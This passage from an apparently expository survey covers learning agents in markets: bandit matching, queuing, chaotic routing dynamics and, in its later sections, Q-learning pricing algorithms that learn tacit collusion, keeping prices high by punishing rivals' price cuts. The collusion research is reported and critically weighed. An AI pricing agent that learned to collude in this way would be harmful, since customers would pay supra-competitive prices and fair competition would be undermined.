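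Liu and colleagues also consider a platform that runs Gale–Shapley in every round. Each hirer ranks workers by an optimistic estimate, as in the UCB algorithm. The estimate is the worker's average so far plus a bonus that is larger for workers the hirer has tried less. This method needs no fixed trial period, but it can fail in a market of three hirers and three workers.

| Hirer | Its true ranking of workers | Worker | Its ranking of hirers |
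|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | B, C, A |
| B | 2, 1, 3 | 2 | A, B, C |
| C | 3, 1, 2 | 3 | C, A, B |

With correct rankings, every hirer gets its first choice. Suppose C mistakenly ranks worker 1 above worker 3. A and C both propose to worker 1, who keeps C and rejects A. A turns to worker 2, who drops B. B turns to worker 1, who drops C, and C ends up with worker 3. So C never gets the trial with worker 1 that would correct its mistake. Its bonus for worker 3 shrinks with each job while its bonus for worker 1 does not, so the mistaken ranking persists. C loses nothing, but A and B keep getting their second choices. When Liu and colleagues simulated such a market, the regret of A and B against their best stable partners grew in proportion to time.

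The bad outcome is also a stable matching, because workers 1 and 2 now have their favourite hirers and would not go back. In general, the UCB platform guarantees regret that grows like log n only against each hirer's worst stable partner. Hirers have little reason to lie if the stable matching is unique and the others rank honestly, because a hirer can then gain at most order log n by submitting false rankings. Whether a hirer could gain more when there are several stable matchings is an open question.

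### Matching without a platform

Most online markets leave hirers to make their own offers. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2020), in *Bandit Learning in Decentralized Matching Markets*, assume that each hirer can see who hired whom in the previous round. The hirer avoids any worker who has just worked for someone the worker prefers over it, and makes an offer to the remaining worker with the highest optimistic estimate.

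Without some randomness, this rule can lead two hirers to compete for the same worker every day, forever. Suppose A and B both like worker 1 best, worker 1 prefers A, and worker 2 prefers B. On day 1 both make an offer to worker 1, and B loses. On day 2 B avoids worker 1 and tries worker 2, but A, which has never hired worker 2, makes an offer there too and loses. On day 3 A returns to worker 1, and so does B, which has still never hired that worker. Each hirer fills its job only every other day, although both could fill their jobs every day. If each hirer occasionally repeats its last choice at random, the cycle eventually breaks.

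With this remedy, regret over T rounds grows at most like (log T)² whatever the preferences, again measured against the hirer's worst stable partner. If all workers rank the hirers alike, it grows like log T even without the random repeats. After a million rounds, log T is about 14 and its square about 190, so the difference is moderate. The general bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the number of hirers. Regret in the paper's simulations was much lower than this bound, and the factor seems to come from the method of proof. Boursier and Perchet report a later algorithm by Zhang and colleagues that achieves log T regret for any preferences, measured against the hirer's best stable partner. Its agents communicate through deliberate collisions.

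In some markets, hirers don't need to communicate or observe their rivals. In *Decentralized, Communication- and Coordination-free Learning in Structured Matching Markets*, Maheshwari, Mazumdar and Sastry (2022) study markets where, whichever hirers and workers are removed, some remaining hirer and worker rank each other first among those left, provided there are still at least as many workers as hirers. That pair can settle whatever the others do, and then another pair can settle among the rest. Markets that meet this condition have only one stable matching, and each hirer's regret grows like log T even though it knows only its own offers, rejections and results. Markets where all workers rank hirers the same way meet the condition. The three-hirer market above does not, because once C and worker 3 have settled, no remaining pair rank each other first. A prefers worker 1, who prefers B,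 who prefers worker 2, who prefers A.

Even in these orderly markets, some hirers lose rounds because others are learning. If all workers rank the hirers alike, the lowest-ranked hirer loses a round whenever a higher-ranked one tries the worker it was counting on. *Bandit Learning in Housing Markets* (Lin, 2025) shows that no algorithm can avoid this kind of loss in a related market, where each participant starts with one item, such as an apartment, and the participants swap. Regret is measured against the one allocation that no group could improve on by trading among themselves. Lin constructs a market of N participants in which every trial by any of N − 1 of them causes a collision for the last. If each needs about (log T)/Δ² trials to tell apart two options whose values differ by Δ, the last participant's regret is of order N(log T)/Δ². Lin's algorithm achieves the same order for every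 participant, so this is the best possible rate without a central coordinator.

### Queues that come back the next day

In both the bandit and the matching models, a failed attempt wastes one round but adds no work to later rounds. But a load that misses its truck still has to move, so today's failures add to tomorrow's demand. Gaitonde and Tardos (2020) study this kind of backlog using data packets in *Stability and Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems*. In each step, queue i receives a new packet with probability λ_i, and every nonempty queue sends its oldest packet to a server of its choice. Server j handles at most one packet and succeeds with probability μ_j. All other packets return to their queues, and each queue learns only whether its own packet got through.

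Leaving aside special cases with queues that receive a packet in every step, a central scheduler can keep the queues bounded if, for every k, the k fastest servers together have more capacity than the k busiest queues need. Gaitonde and Tardos prove that queues that learn with low regret also keep the backlog bounded on average if this condition would still hold with every arrival rate doubled. For example, suppose two queues receive packets in 40% and 20% of steps, and two servers succeed 90% and 50% of the time. Doubling the arrival rates gives 80% and 40%. The faster server's 90% exceeds the busier queue's 80%, and the combined capacity of 1.4 packets a step exceeds the combined arrival rate of 1.2, so the backlog stays bounded on average. With any factor smaller than two, low regret does not always prevent the backlog from growing.

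This guarantee depends on a priority rule that makes each server take the oldest packet that reaches it. If servers chose at random instead, the spare capacity needed would grow at least as fast as the cube root of the number of queues. Many lightly used queues, each doing the best it could for itself, could crowd the best servers while a busy queue fell further behind. Under the priority rule, the busy queue's packets grow older until servers always take them first, and the other queues learn to use other servers.

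Minimising regret is also short-sighted here, because a queue that lets others clear their old packets now will face fewer of them later. Boursier and Perchet describe a later paper in which Gaitonde and Tardos let each queue choose fixed probabilities for the servers to minimise its long-run backlog. At a Nash equilibrium among these patient queues, the factor falls from 2 to e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. This is the reciprocal of 63%, the share of slots filled when a large number of agents choose at random among the same number of slots. But these queues know all the rates in advance, and nobody has established how much larger the factor would be if they had to learn them.

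Sentenac and colleagues proved that queues aiming for low policy regret, which accounts for how rivals respond to each policy, can still be unstable when the factor is below 2. They also designed a strategy that needs hardly any spare capacity, provided every queue follows it and they all stay synchronized. In a model by Freund and colleagues, the queues bid for service and the highest bidder goes first, which makes a simpler algorithm possible.

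In some queuing systems, a server can hold a few packets for later and returns or drops only those that don't fit. Gaitonde and Tardos leave out this storage to keep their model simple, but Abel and colleagues study it in their work on small buffers.

### How real hiring and scheduling differ

The regret bounds assume far more repetition than most hiring allows. Liu, Mania and Jordan's formula for the platform's trial period gives about 3,100 jobs for each pairing of hirer and worker when there are ten hirers, ten workers, 100,000 rounds, a smallest relevant difference in value of 0.1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. A company that buys image labels by the thousand might manage that, but one that fills a permanent post cannot rehire the same candidate to improve its estimate. Opportunities to gather information can also be scarce, as when medical graduates can attend only a few hospital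 interviews.

Participants also come and go. Rosenski and colleagues' method for multi-player bandits restarts the learning at intervals, so that each arrival or departure disrupts only one interval. With 25 such changes in 10,000 rounds, it would use 500 intervals of 20 rounds, just enough to try each of ten slots twice. The agents must also share a clock and know the number of changes in advance. If agents may arrive at any time but none leaves early, a simpler method keeps the growth of regret at log T multiplied by the number of agents. Many devices are also silent most of the time. In one European radio band, each device may transmit for only 1% of the time, so its rivals change from moment to moment even if the population is fixed.

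The matching results assume that workers rank hirers correctly from the first day, never change their rankings and never bargain. Liu, Mania and Jordan expected most of their results to extend to workers who are also learning, but left the proofs to later work. Wages could help. Cen and Shah showed that a platform can set payments between the two sides so that the matching with the highest total value is the only stable one, which removes the trap in the three-hirer example. But a wage that rises with demand, like the carriers' prices in the freight simulation, also changes what each worker is worth to a hirer while the hirer is still estimating it.

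Finally, most of the guarantees require all or nearly all the agents to run the same algorithm, but competing firms buy their software from different vendors, and language-model agents may follow no fixed learning rule at all. Some guarantees also require agents to see whom their rivals hired, which firms seldom publish.

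## Theory: when simultaneous learning cycles or turns chaotic

Agents can fail to settle on stable choices even if they all follow the same learning rule and see every result they need. In *The route to chaos in routing games*, Thiparat Chotibut and colleagues prove this for a market with two routes or suppliers that become slower or more expensive with use. The agents' choices can swing back and forth forever, even though the market's only equilibrium also has the lowest possible total delay or expense.

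### Multiplicative weights at two depots

Their agents use multiplicative weights, the round-by-round form of exponential weights. After each round, an agent multiplies each option's probability by a factor that shrinks as the option's cost rises. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, so probability shifts towards the options that cost less.

Suppose 600 trucks choose between depots A and B each morning, and every truck at a depot adds 0.1 minutes to everyone's wait there. Each truck's agent learns both waits in the evening and multiplies its probability of choosing each depot by e^(−0.05), or about 0.95, for every minute of wait there. If 60% of the trucks chose A, the waits were 36 minutes at A and 24 at B. The 12-minute difference divides the odds of choosing A by e^0.6, or 1.82, so the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.82 and about 45% of the trucks choose A the next day.

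For a very large number of identical agents, the general formula is

x' = x / (x + (1 − x) exp(a(x − b)))

where x is the share using option one, x' is the share in the next round, and b is the equilibrium share, at which both options cost the same. The parameter a combines learning speed and total demand. If each user adds α to the cost of option one or β to the cost of option two, there are N users and the learning speed is r, then a = (α + β)Nr and b = β/(α + β). In the example, a = 0.2 × 600 × 0.05 = 6 and b = 0.5. Doubling the number of trucks affects the shares exactly as doubling the learning speed would.

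### The stability condition

Each round changes the logarithm of the odds, x/(1 − x), by −a(x − b). Near the equilibrium, a small change in this logarithm changes the share by b(1 − b) times as much. A small deviation d = x − b therefore becomes

d' ≈ (1 − ab(1 − b)) d

The deviation shrinks if the factor in front of d lies between −1 and 1. Since a is positive, this means

a < 2 / (b(1 − b))

For b = 0.5, the limit is 8. With a = 6, the factor is −0.5, so each day the trucks overshoot the even split by half as much as the day before. With 1,200 trucks, a is 12 and the factor is −2, so small deviations double each day.

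| Day | Share at A, 600 trucks (a = 6) | Share at A, 1,200 trucks (a = 12) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.07 |

In the last column, the swings grow until the share alternates between about 7% and 93%, much like the swings produced when all fifty agents avoided whichever carrier had been full the day before. At this learning speed, the even split between the two depots becomes unstable above 800 trucks.

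### Normal averages, high costs

Chotibut and colleagues prove that, for b = 0.5, the shares converge to the equilibrium from any mixed start if a is at most 8. If a is above 8, almost every start leads to a cycle in which the shares alternate between two values.

If one depot is slower per truck than the other, b is no longer 0.5 and high enough demand produces chaos. With b = 0.7, for example, rising demand leads first to a cycle of two shares, then to a cycle of four, and eventually to shares that never repeat. Chaos here follows Li and Yorke's definition, which requires an uncountable set of starting shares where the paths from any two repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then move apart. The proof does not show that most starting shares belong to this set, and at some high levels of demand a typical path may still end in a regular cycle.

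The average share nevertheless converges to b in every case. Over T rounds, the logarithm of the odds changes by −a times the sum of the deviations from b. The shares stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1, so this change is bounded, and the average deviation shrinks to zero as T grows. The two depots' average waits also become equal.

The trucks' own average wait is another matter, because most of them are at the crowded depot every day. In the long run,

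average cost / lowest possible cost = 1 + Var(x) / (b(1 − b))

where Var(x) is the variance of the share over time. With 1,200 trucks, the ratio is about 1.74, so a truck waits 104 minutes on average instead of 60. As a grows, nearly all the trucks end up at the same depot each day and the ratio approaches 2, its worst possible value, even though the price of anarchy is 1.

This is consistent with the guarantees for agents with vanishing regret, because regret need not vanish when the learning speed is fixed. A truck that always used depot A would wait 60 minutes a day on average. Each learner waits 44 minutes longer than that, and this difference is its regret.

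The damage can be worse when costs rise more than proportionally with use. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026), Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues prove that if the cost of each of two identical options grows with the p-th power of its load, the ratio of average to minimum cost approaches 2^p. If waits grew with the cube of the number of trucks, the average wait could approach eight times the minimum.

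### Other learning rules

Multiplicative weights is one of a family of learning rules called follow-the-regularised-leader. Each rule chooses the probabilities that minimise past costs plus a penalty for lopsided choices, and the rules differ in the penalty. In *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (2021), Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues prove for a large part of this family that high demand makes the equilibrium unstable and that, unless the two options are identical, high demand eventually produces chaos. They also find games in which a stable equilibrium and chaos coexist, and the starting share determines which one the agents reach. Someone who tested stability using only small deviations from equilibrium would wrongly judge such a market safe. Piliouras and colleagues add an example of chaos under projected gradient descent, a standard optimisation method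 that the earlier proof does not cover.

Seemingly minor details of a learning rule can matter. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, compare multiplicative weights with a model of biological selection and one in which agents imitate each other. All three approach the same equations as their steps become very small, but with larger steps they can behave very differently, even in simple games with two options.

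Faster learning does not always mean more disorder. In *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026), agents also respond to a shared signal about extreme events at one of two options, and very fast learning produces regular cycles. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2023) show in *Memory loss can prevent chaos in games dynamics* that forgetting can also prevent chaos. Language-model agents follow none of these formulas, but they can also oscillate between routes when acting as commuters, and orders can swing in supply chains they run.

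### When learning does converge

Many results showing that learning settles concern potential games. In these games, when one agent alone changes its choice, a single function called the potential changes by exactly as much as the quantity that agent is trying to minimize. Every congestion game is a potential game. In the depot example, a depot with n trucks contributes 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 0.1n to the potential. If a truck moves from a depot with 360 trucks to one with 240, its wait falls from 36 minutes to 24.1, and the potential also falls by 11.9. When agents improve their choices one at a time, the potential falls with every move. There are finitely many arrangements, so the agents must eventually reach an equilibrium.

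The argument fails when agents move simultaneously. Suppose two trucks are both at A, and the wait in minutes at each depot equals the number of trucks there. The potential is 1 + 2 = 3. If one truck moves to B, the potential falls to 1 + 1 = 2, but if both move, it stays at 3. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) proves that even two agents using multiplicative weights can cycle or become chaotic in this way if their steps are large enough.

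Small steps prevent this overshooting, even when agents learn at different speeds. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) studies agents with different learning speeds and starting probabilities. The market settles if every agent learns slowly enough. In a preprint, Bielawski and colleagues give an explicit sufficient condition: a would be below 8 even if every agent learned at the fastest agent's speed.

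Another remedy, from Palaiopanos and colleagues, is to multiply each probability by 1 − εc instead of (1 − ε)^c, where c is the option's cost and ε sets the learning speed. This version converges in every congestion game as long as ε is small enough to keep the factor positive, but that can require slow learning. With 1,200 trucks the wait could reach 120 minutes, so ε must be below 1/120. At that speed a is only about 2, and ordinary multiplicative weights would converge too.

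An agent can also start with large steps and shrink them over time, as the standard methods for making regret vanish do. Chotibut and colleagues object that this may take too long. If the learning speed in the depot example falls as 1/√t, where t is the day, then with 1,200 trucks, a stays above 8 for 900 days. With 2,400 trucks, it stays above 8 for 3,600 days, or about ten years. If demand itself grows in proportion to √t, a never falls. Tiny steps also make an agent very slow to adapt when a depot actually changes.

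The depots are stable with few trucks because *a* is small, but having few agents does not guarantee stability in general. Chotibut and colleagues cite simulations by Appavoo and colleagues in which twenty mobile devices chose among three networks. Multiplicative weights and a bandit version of it failed to settle and did worse than simple greedy rules.

A more recent paper, *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis, 2026), shows that agents can converge to an equilibrium when each sees the cost and number of users only for the resources it chose. Each agent uses these numbers to estimate how the others are choosing on average, and a correction pulls its own probabilities towards that average. The probabilities themselves converge, not just their averages over time. After t rounds, the most that any agent could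 expect to gain by deviating has shrunk at least as fast as t^(−1/3), so making that bound ten times smaller takes a thousand times as many rounds. The result requires all the agents to use the algorithm, have the same options and know how many agents there are.

Outside potential games, even tiny learning steps may not prevent cycles or chaos. Piliouras and colleagues construct a game with six agents and two options each in which learning is chaotic in continuous time, the limit of ever smaller steps. Swap regret still vanishes at the fastest possible rate. This chaos requires a perfectly symmetric start, but in their simulations a slight asymmetry led to various cycles instead of an equilibrium. In *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (2026), agents can oscillate persistently around an equilibrium even when it is the only one.

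Researchers have also studied games with randomly drawn payoffs to see what typically happens when no special structure helps the agents. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) find in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* that the range of settings in which learning converges to a stable point shrinks to zero as the number of players grows. *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick game* (2026), however, finds that in one class of many-player random games, learning nearly always settles if agents forget the past quickly enough. With longer memories, agents may reach any of several resting points or never settle.

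### Why tuning one agent alone can mislead

An owner who tests an agent alone sees almost none of this feedback. Suppose 1,200 trucks use the two depots, but only a fraction s of them learn and the rest always split evenly. When the learners shift, total traffic shifts only s times as much, so the stability condition applies to s × a instead of a. At the learning speed of 0.05, s × a is 0.12 if only a fleet of 12 trucks learns. If half of the trucks learn, s × a is 6 and the shares still settle. Once more than two thirds learn, s × a exceeds 8 and the even split becomes unstable.

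The owner of the 12 trucks could choose a speed of 0.5, ten times as fast. The effective a would then be 1.2, so the test would show no instability. The trucks would also react sooner when a depot lost a loading bay, so faster learning would look better in the test. But if all 1,200 trucks adopted the same setting, a would be 120.

A planner could choose the speed that makes a equal to 4. The factor 1 − ab(1 − b) is then zero, and small deviations disappear fastest. With 1,200 trucks, that speed is about 0.017. Piliouras and colleagues argue that independent agents are unlikely to find it, because they would need to know the total number of users and exactly how costs rise with use. People may not choose cautious speeds either, since Bielawski and colleagues cite experiments in which people adjusted their choices much faster than the standard regret guarantees allow.

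Having agents learn at different speeds does not guarantee that a market avoids chaos. Bielawski and colleagues simulated a market with 999 types of agent, whose speeds corresponded to values of a from 6 to 42, and it was still chaotic. They also prove that if the two options differ and all the agents learn fast enough, chaos is inevitable whatever their mix of speeds.

An owner whose trucks are caught in the cycle has a reason to change the agent. Always using the same depot would cut the average wait from 104 minutes to 60, and going to yesterday's crowded depot would cut it to about 8. If enough owners changed their agents, they would break the cycle, and the theorems do not cover agents that switch rules. But the owner would have to notice the alternation, which does not show up in average waits per depot. Chaotic swings would also be harder to exploit.

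## Simulations: Q-learning sellers that learn to punish price cuts

Exponential weights and similar methods keep one running score for each price, whatever the rival charged the day before. A seller that uses them cannot learn that cutting its price today leads to a lower rival price tomorrow. A seller that uses Q-learning can, because the method scores each price separately for each situation and counts future profits as well as current ones. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let Q-learning sellers compete in simulated markets. Prices settled well above the competitive level, and when one seller cut its price, the other cut too for a few periods and then went back to the higher price. Economists still disagree about what this means for real markets.

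### The table and the update rule

A Q-learning seller keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each price it may charge. The state is the pair of prices the two sellers charged in the previous period. The cell Q(s, a) is the seller's estimate of the total profit it will earn if it charges price a in state s and afterwards always charges the price with the highest estimate in the row for the current state. In this total, each period of delay multiplies a profit by the discount factor δ, which is 0.95 in the main experiment. A steady profit of 36 a period is therefore worth 36/(1 − 0.95) = 720.

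After each period, the seller updates the one cell it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s', a')]

where π is the profit it earned, s' is the new state, and the maximum is the highest value in the row for s'. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves.

For example, suppose the two coffee brands both charged 7 dollars yesterday, and one of them tries 5.50 today. It earns 40.5 instead of 36. The cell for charging 5.50 in state (7, 7) held 700, and the best value in the row for the new state, (5.50, 7), is 680. With α = 0.15, the new estimate is 0.85 × 700 + 0.15 × (40.5 + 0.95 × 680), or about 698. The estimate fell even though the cut raised today's profit, because the new state is worth less. If the rival keeps answering cuts with low prices, the values in that row will fall further and lower the estimated value of cutting, even though the seller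 has no model of how its rival thinks.

The seller needs to try prices that look bad, since otherwise most cells would never change. In period t, it picks a price at random with probability e^(−βt), and otherwise picks the price with the highest value in the current row. In the main experiment β is 0.000004, so the seller picks at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods, but only 2% of the time after a million. With 15 prices there are 225 states and 3,375 cells, and random picks alone update each cell about twenty times over the run.

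A single Q-learner in an environment with fixed rules will find the best policy under fairly mild conditions. When a rival is also learning, the rules keep changing and this guarantee no longer holds. Researchers therefore have to simulate the sellers and then check what they learned.

### Two sellers and fifteen prices

Calvano and colleagues use a standard demand formula called logit, in which seller i's sales are

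q_i = exp((2 − p_i)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p_1)/0.25) + exp((2 − p_2)/0.25) + 1]

The 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. Each unit costs the seller 1. The competitive price is about 1.47, at which each seller serves 47% of the customers, and the monopoly price is about 1.93, at which each serves 37%. The sellers choose among 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97.

The experiment covered 10,000 combinations of α and β, with 1,000 sessions for each. A session ended when both sellers' preferred prices in all 225 states had stayed the same for 100,000 periods. Nearly all sessions got there, after anything from 400,000 periods to several million. The main outcome is the profit gain:

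Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The average profit gain was between 70% and 90% across all the combinations and 85% in the main setting, with α = 0.15. The corresponding price index is lower because profits change little near the monopoly price. If both sellers charged the same price, a profit gain of 85% would require a price of about 1.77, or a price index of 0.65.

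| Market | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| Two sellers, one with half the other's unit cost | 76% |
| Two sellers, large random swings in demand | 70% |
| Two sellers, 100 prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | under 60% |

Some of the decline with more sellers comes from poorer learning. Four sellers need tables of more than 750,000 cells, but the exploration schedule stayed the same. When Calvano and colleagues let three sellers explore more, the gain rose to about 75%. In early laboratory experiments with people, tacit collusion was common with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four. Some later experiments found that people colluded about as well as these algorithms.

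The study did not test lasting changes in one seller's costs. This is a significant gap because a seller would be unable to distinguish a rival's undercutting from a price cut that reflected lower costs.

### What happens after a price cut

High prices alone do not prove tacit collusion, since they may not depend on any threat of punishment. One check is to make punishment impossible or pointless. Sellers without memory cannot react to a price cut, and their profit gain was only slightly above the 12% or so that the coarse price grid can produce by itself. The grid has this effect because the nearest available price may be a little above the competitive one. Sellers that put little weight on future profits have no reason to avoid punishment, and their gain was 16% with a discount factor of δ = 0.35.

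The best-known check is a forced price cut. Once a session had settled, the experimenters made one seller cut its price for a single period, then let both follow their tables again. When both had settled at 1.78, the most common shared price, cutting to about 1.60 raised the first seller's profit by about 10% for that period. In the next period, the other seller dropped its price to about 1.54, whatever the size of the cut. The first seller's price was just above that on average, and its profit was about a fifth lower than before the cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The cut was unprofitable overall in more than 95% of cases and typically cost the seller 3% to 4% of its discounted profit.

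After a small forced price cut, both sellers go below the forced price before they recover, which would be odd if the market were simply drifting back to its resting point. The punishments are temporary because each seller often cuts its price by accident while still exploring, and a permanent price war would soon trap them both. In 92% of sessions, the sellers returned to their usual prices from every possible pair of prices.

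The experimenters could also read each seller's finished table and calculate the best reply to it. In about half of the sessions in the main setting, each seller was playing an exact best reply at the prices they reached. The average loss from imperfect replies was 0.2%, so a seller that knew everything about its trained rival could hardly have done better.

### Sellers that take turns

Two companies' programs are unlikely to change their prices at the same moment, so in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2018) has two Q-learning sellers take turns. Each price lasts two periods, and the seller whose turn it is chooses its price based only on its rival's current price. With 15 possible prices, each seller would need a table of 225 cells instead of 3,375.

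When the sellers have only a few prices to choose from, they often settle at high prices, which they sustain by punishing price cuts. With more prices, they increasingly fall into a cycle in which prices drift down and then jump back up, as in some petrol markets. The average price in these cycles is above the competitive level, but the cycles are generally not equilibria, so at least one seller could do better by changing its strategy. Klein's results support the original finding mainly when sellers have few prices to choose from. Taking turns may also make coordination easier, because a seller that has just raised its price cannot change it while its rival decides whether to follow. Calvano and colleagues doubt that software that can reprice at any time is bound in this way.

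### Would a firm want such a seller?

A typical run in the original experiment took about 850,000 periods to settle. Hettich (2021) points out in *Algorithmic Collusion* that this is more than three years at 30 price changes an hour, the most that Amazon's interface allows. Profits start to rise well before the sellers finish learning, but only modestly at first.

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, argue that the delay makes the result irrelevant under the experiment's own discount factor. With δ = 0.95, profits after the first 165 periods make up less than 0.1% of a seller's total discounted profit. During those 165 periods, the sellers choose prices almost entirely at random. They still earn about a quarter more than the competitive profit, but only because most of the 15 available prices are above the competitive price. If the grid of prices is centred on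 the competitive price and starts just above cost, random pricing earns over a fifth less than the competitive profit.

The number 165 depends on the discount factor, and no firm that reprices every two minutes would discount the future so steeply. At a realistic interest rate, profits three years away would matter a good deal, so δ would have to be very close to 1. Q-learning works poorly at such values. Den Boer and colleagues simulated a simpler market with only two prices, competitive and monopoly, and found that the share of sessions ending in a collusive equilibrium fell to zero as δ approached 1.

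This two-price market is small enough to list every possible strategy. There are three equilibria in which each seller's strategy is the best reply to the other's:

- Both always charge the low price.
- Both charge the high price until someone cuts, and the low price forever after.
- Both charge the high price if they charged the same price last time, and the low price otherwise.

The second and third involve punishment. The second exists only once the sellers' random exploration has fallen below about 52%, and the third only once it has fallen below about 29%. This partly explains the long wait. With δ = 0.95, about 43% of sessions ended in one of these two, yet both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time. Many of the high prices therefore came from strategies that were not in equilibrium.

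The critics also show that testing sellers with a forced price cut can mislead. Suppose both sellers charge the high price except just after seller 1 alone has cut. If an experimenter forces seller 1 to cut, both charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one, and seller 1 earns less overall than if it had not cut. This looks like successful punishment. But seller 1 keeps charging the high price when seller 2 cuts, so seller 2 could undercut it in every period without being punished.

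This is a sound objection to inferring collusion from price paths alone, but it is weaker against the calculation of best replies, which would have revealed seller 2's missed opportunity. When both sellers charge well above the competitive price, a cut would raise today's profit, so it can be unprofitable overall only because of how the rival reacts. In the half of sessions where both sellers were playing exact best replies, the average profit gain was still 85%. Punishment therefore seems to support the high prices in many of the fifteen-price sessions, though not all. Den Boer and colleagues do not claim that most of those sessions were non-collusive.

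I think their strongest argument concerns the choice of software. They let Q-learning compete with Exp3, a bandit version of exponential weights. With δ = 0.9999, the sellers earned these discounted profits, on a scale from 0 (the competitive profit) to 1 (the monopoly profit):

| Own software | Rival uses Exp3 | Rival uses Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Q-learning | 0.26 | 0.49 |

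A principal earns more with Exp3 whatever the rival uses, but both would earn more if both used Q-learning, so the choice of algorithm is a prisoner's dilemma. However, the comparison covers only about the first 84,500 periods, and the Q-learner is still picking at random 71% of the time when it ends. The comparison therefore shows how much the long exploration reduces earnings, but not whether Exp3 would also beat a Q-learner that had finished training.

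The original experiment also starts both sellers at the same moment, with the same price grid and settings, and fills in their first tables using profits that a real seller would not yet know. In the 2026 version of *Artificial Collusion*, the critics conclude that so much synchronisation suggests the need for an explicit cartel agreement. That may overstate the importance of shared learning settings, since in 2022 they expected similar results if each firm chose its own α and β within natural bounds. They still think algorithmic collusion is possible. Den Boer and Meylahn have designed their own algorithm that can learn to collude with a willing rival and compete against others.

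### High prices from poor exploration

A different objection is that sellers may charge high prices because they have failed to discover that cutting them would raise profits. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, compare two kinds of learner. One updates only its estimate for the price it charged, as ordinary Q-learning does, and can end up close to the monopoly price. The other also works out what every other price would have earned, and can end up at the competitive price. In a longer paper, *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (2022), they find the same contrast when sellers give no weight to future profits, so the threat of later punishment cannot explain the high prices in that case.

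Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) reply in *Algorithmic collusion* that the difference comes from how the sellers explore. The original sellers explored at random. Asker and colleagues instead start every value in the table far too high. Each time a seller tries a price, it earns less than the table predicts and lowers that value, so it moves on to another price, until the values are realistic. After that, the starting values no longer push it to experiment.

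To test this explanation, they ran both methods in a market with identical goods, a unit cost of 1 and buyers who will pay up to 2.

| Sellers | Random exploration | Starting values too high |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Almost always about 1.07, the lowest price above cost | Well above cost |
| Memory, little weight on the future | Competitive | High |
| Memory, much weight on the future | High, with over 80% of monopoly profit | High |

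With random exploration, prices rise only when the sellers have memory and give future profits enough weight for punishment to deter them, and the sellers do punish forced price cuts. With the other method, prices are high in every case, and sellers that have no memory or give the future little weight do not punish cuts. This answers Asker and colleagues, but only for the original experiment. It also casts some doubt on one of the original paper's robustness checks, in which sellers with very high starting values and no random exploration seemed to collude almost perfectly. Other common algorithms also produce high prices without punishment.

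Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin, who simulated a market modelled on the energy sector, also suspect that too little exploration causes what they call seemingly collusive outcomes. If so, more exploration should reduce profit gains and make exact best replies less common, but in the original experiment it tended to do the opposite. Lambin and Andréa Epivent found something harder to explain: the sellers punish price rises as well as price cuts. Calvano and colleagues accept this in their reply and call it puzzling. A price rise by one seller normally helps the other, so the punishments may partly be a learned reaction to anything unfamiliar.

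The reply does not deal with the choice between Q-learning and other software, and it leaves the problem of slow learning to faster algorithms.

### Faster learners and new rivals

Q-learning is slow partly because it learns about each cell in its table separately, so what it learns about charging 1.58 doesn't help it judge 1.62. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which can apply what it learns about one price to similar prices. Whether this makes collusion more likely is unclear. Den Boer and colleagues report that Abada, Lambin and Nikolay Tchakarov found that more sophisticated algorithms tended to defect to competitive prices. But Calvano and colleagues cite work by Kevin Frick in which actor-critic learners, which estimate both the value of each state and the best way to act in it, learned to collude much faster than Q-learners. Friedrich and colleagues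 (2025) found that deep learners can also collude when selling goods that have a fixed supply and must be sold by a certain date, such as airline tickets and hotel rooms. The outcome probably depends on the particular algorithm and market, so it isn't safe to generalise from the Q-learning results or from any single deep-learning result.

The other way to save time is to train a seller before it enters the market. Calvano and colleagues tested how much of the training carries over by pairing each trained seller with a new trained partner and switching off random exploration. The average profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, evidently because each pair had learned its own way of coordinating, which didn't carry over to a new partner. The sellers then adapted to each other in less than a tenth of the original time, but ended with a somewhat lower gain unless they were allowed to explore again.

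Training helps, but it doesn't produce a seller that can collude with every seller it is paired with. The test was also easy in some respects, since both sellers had learned by the same method in exactly the same market. Den Boer and colleagues cite work by Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn in which collusion broke down when sellers moved from their training environment to a different market. They add that a program can practise Go against itself because the rules are known, but a seller needs real customers to learn how they respond to prices.

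## Simulations: high prices from price tests run at the same time

Q-learning sellers can learn to punish price cuts only if they observe their rivals' prices. Sellers that ignore their rivals completely can also end up with high prices, because when their price tests happen to coincide, both sellers misjudge how their customers respond to prices.

### Two sellers that misread their sales

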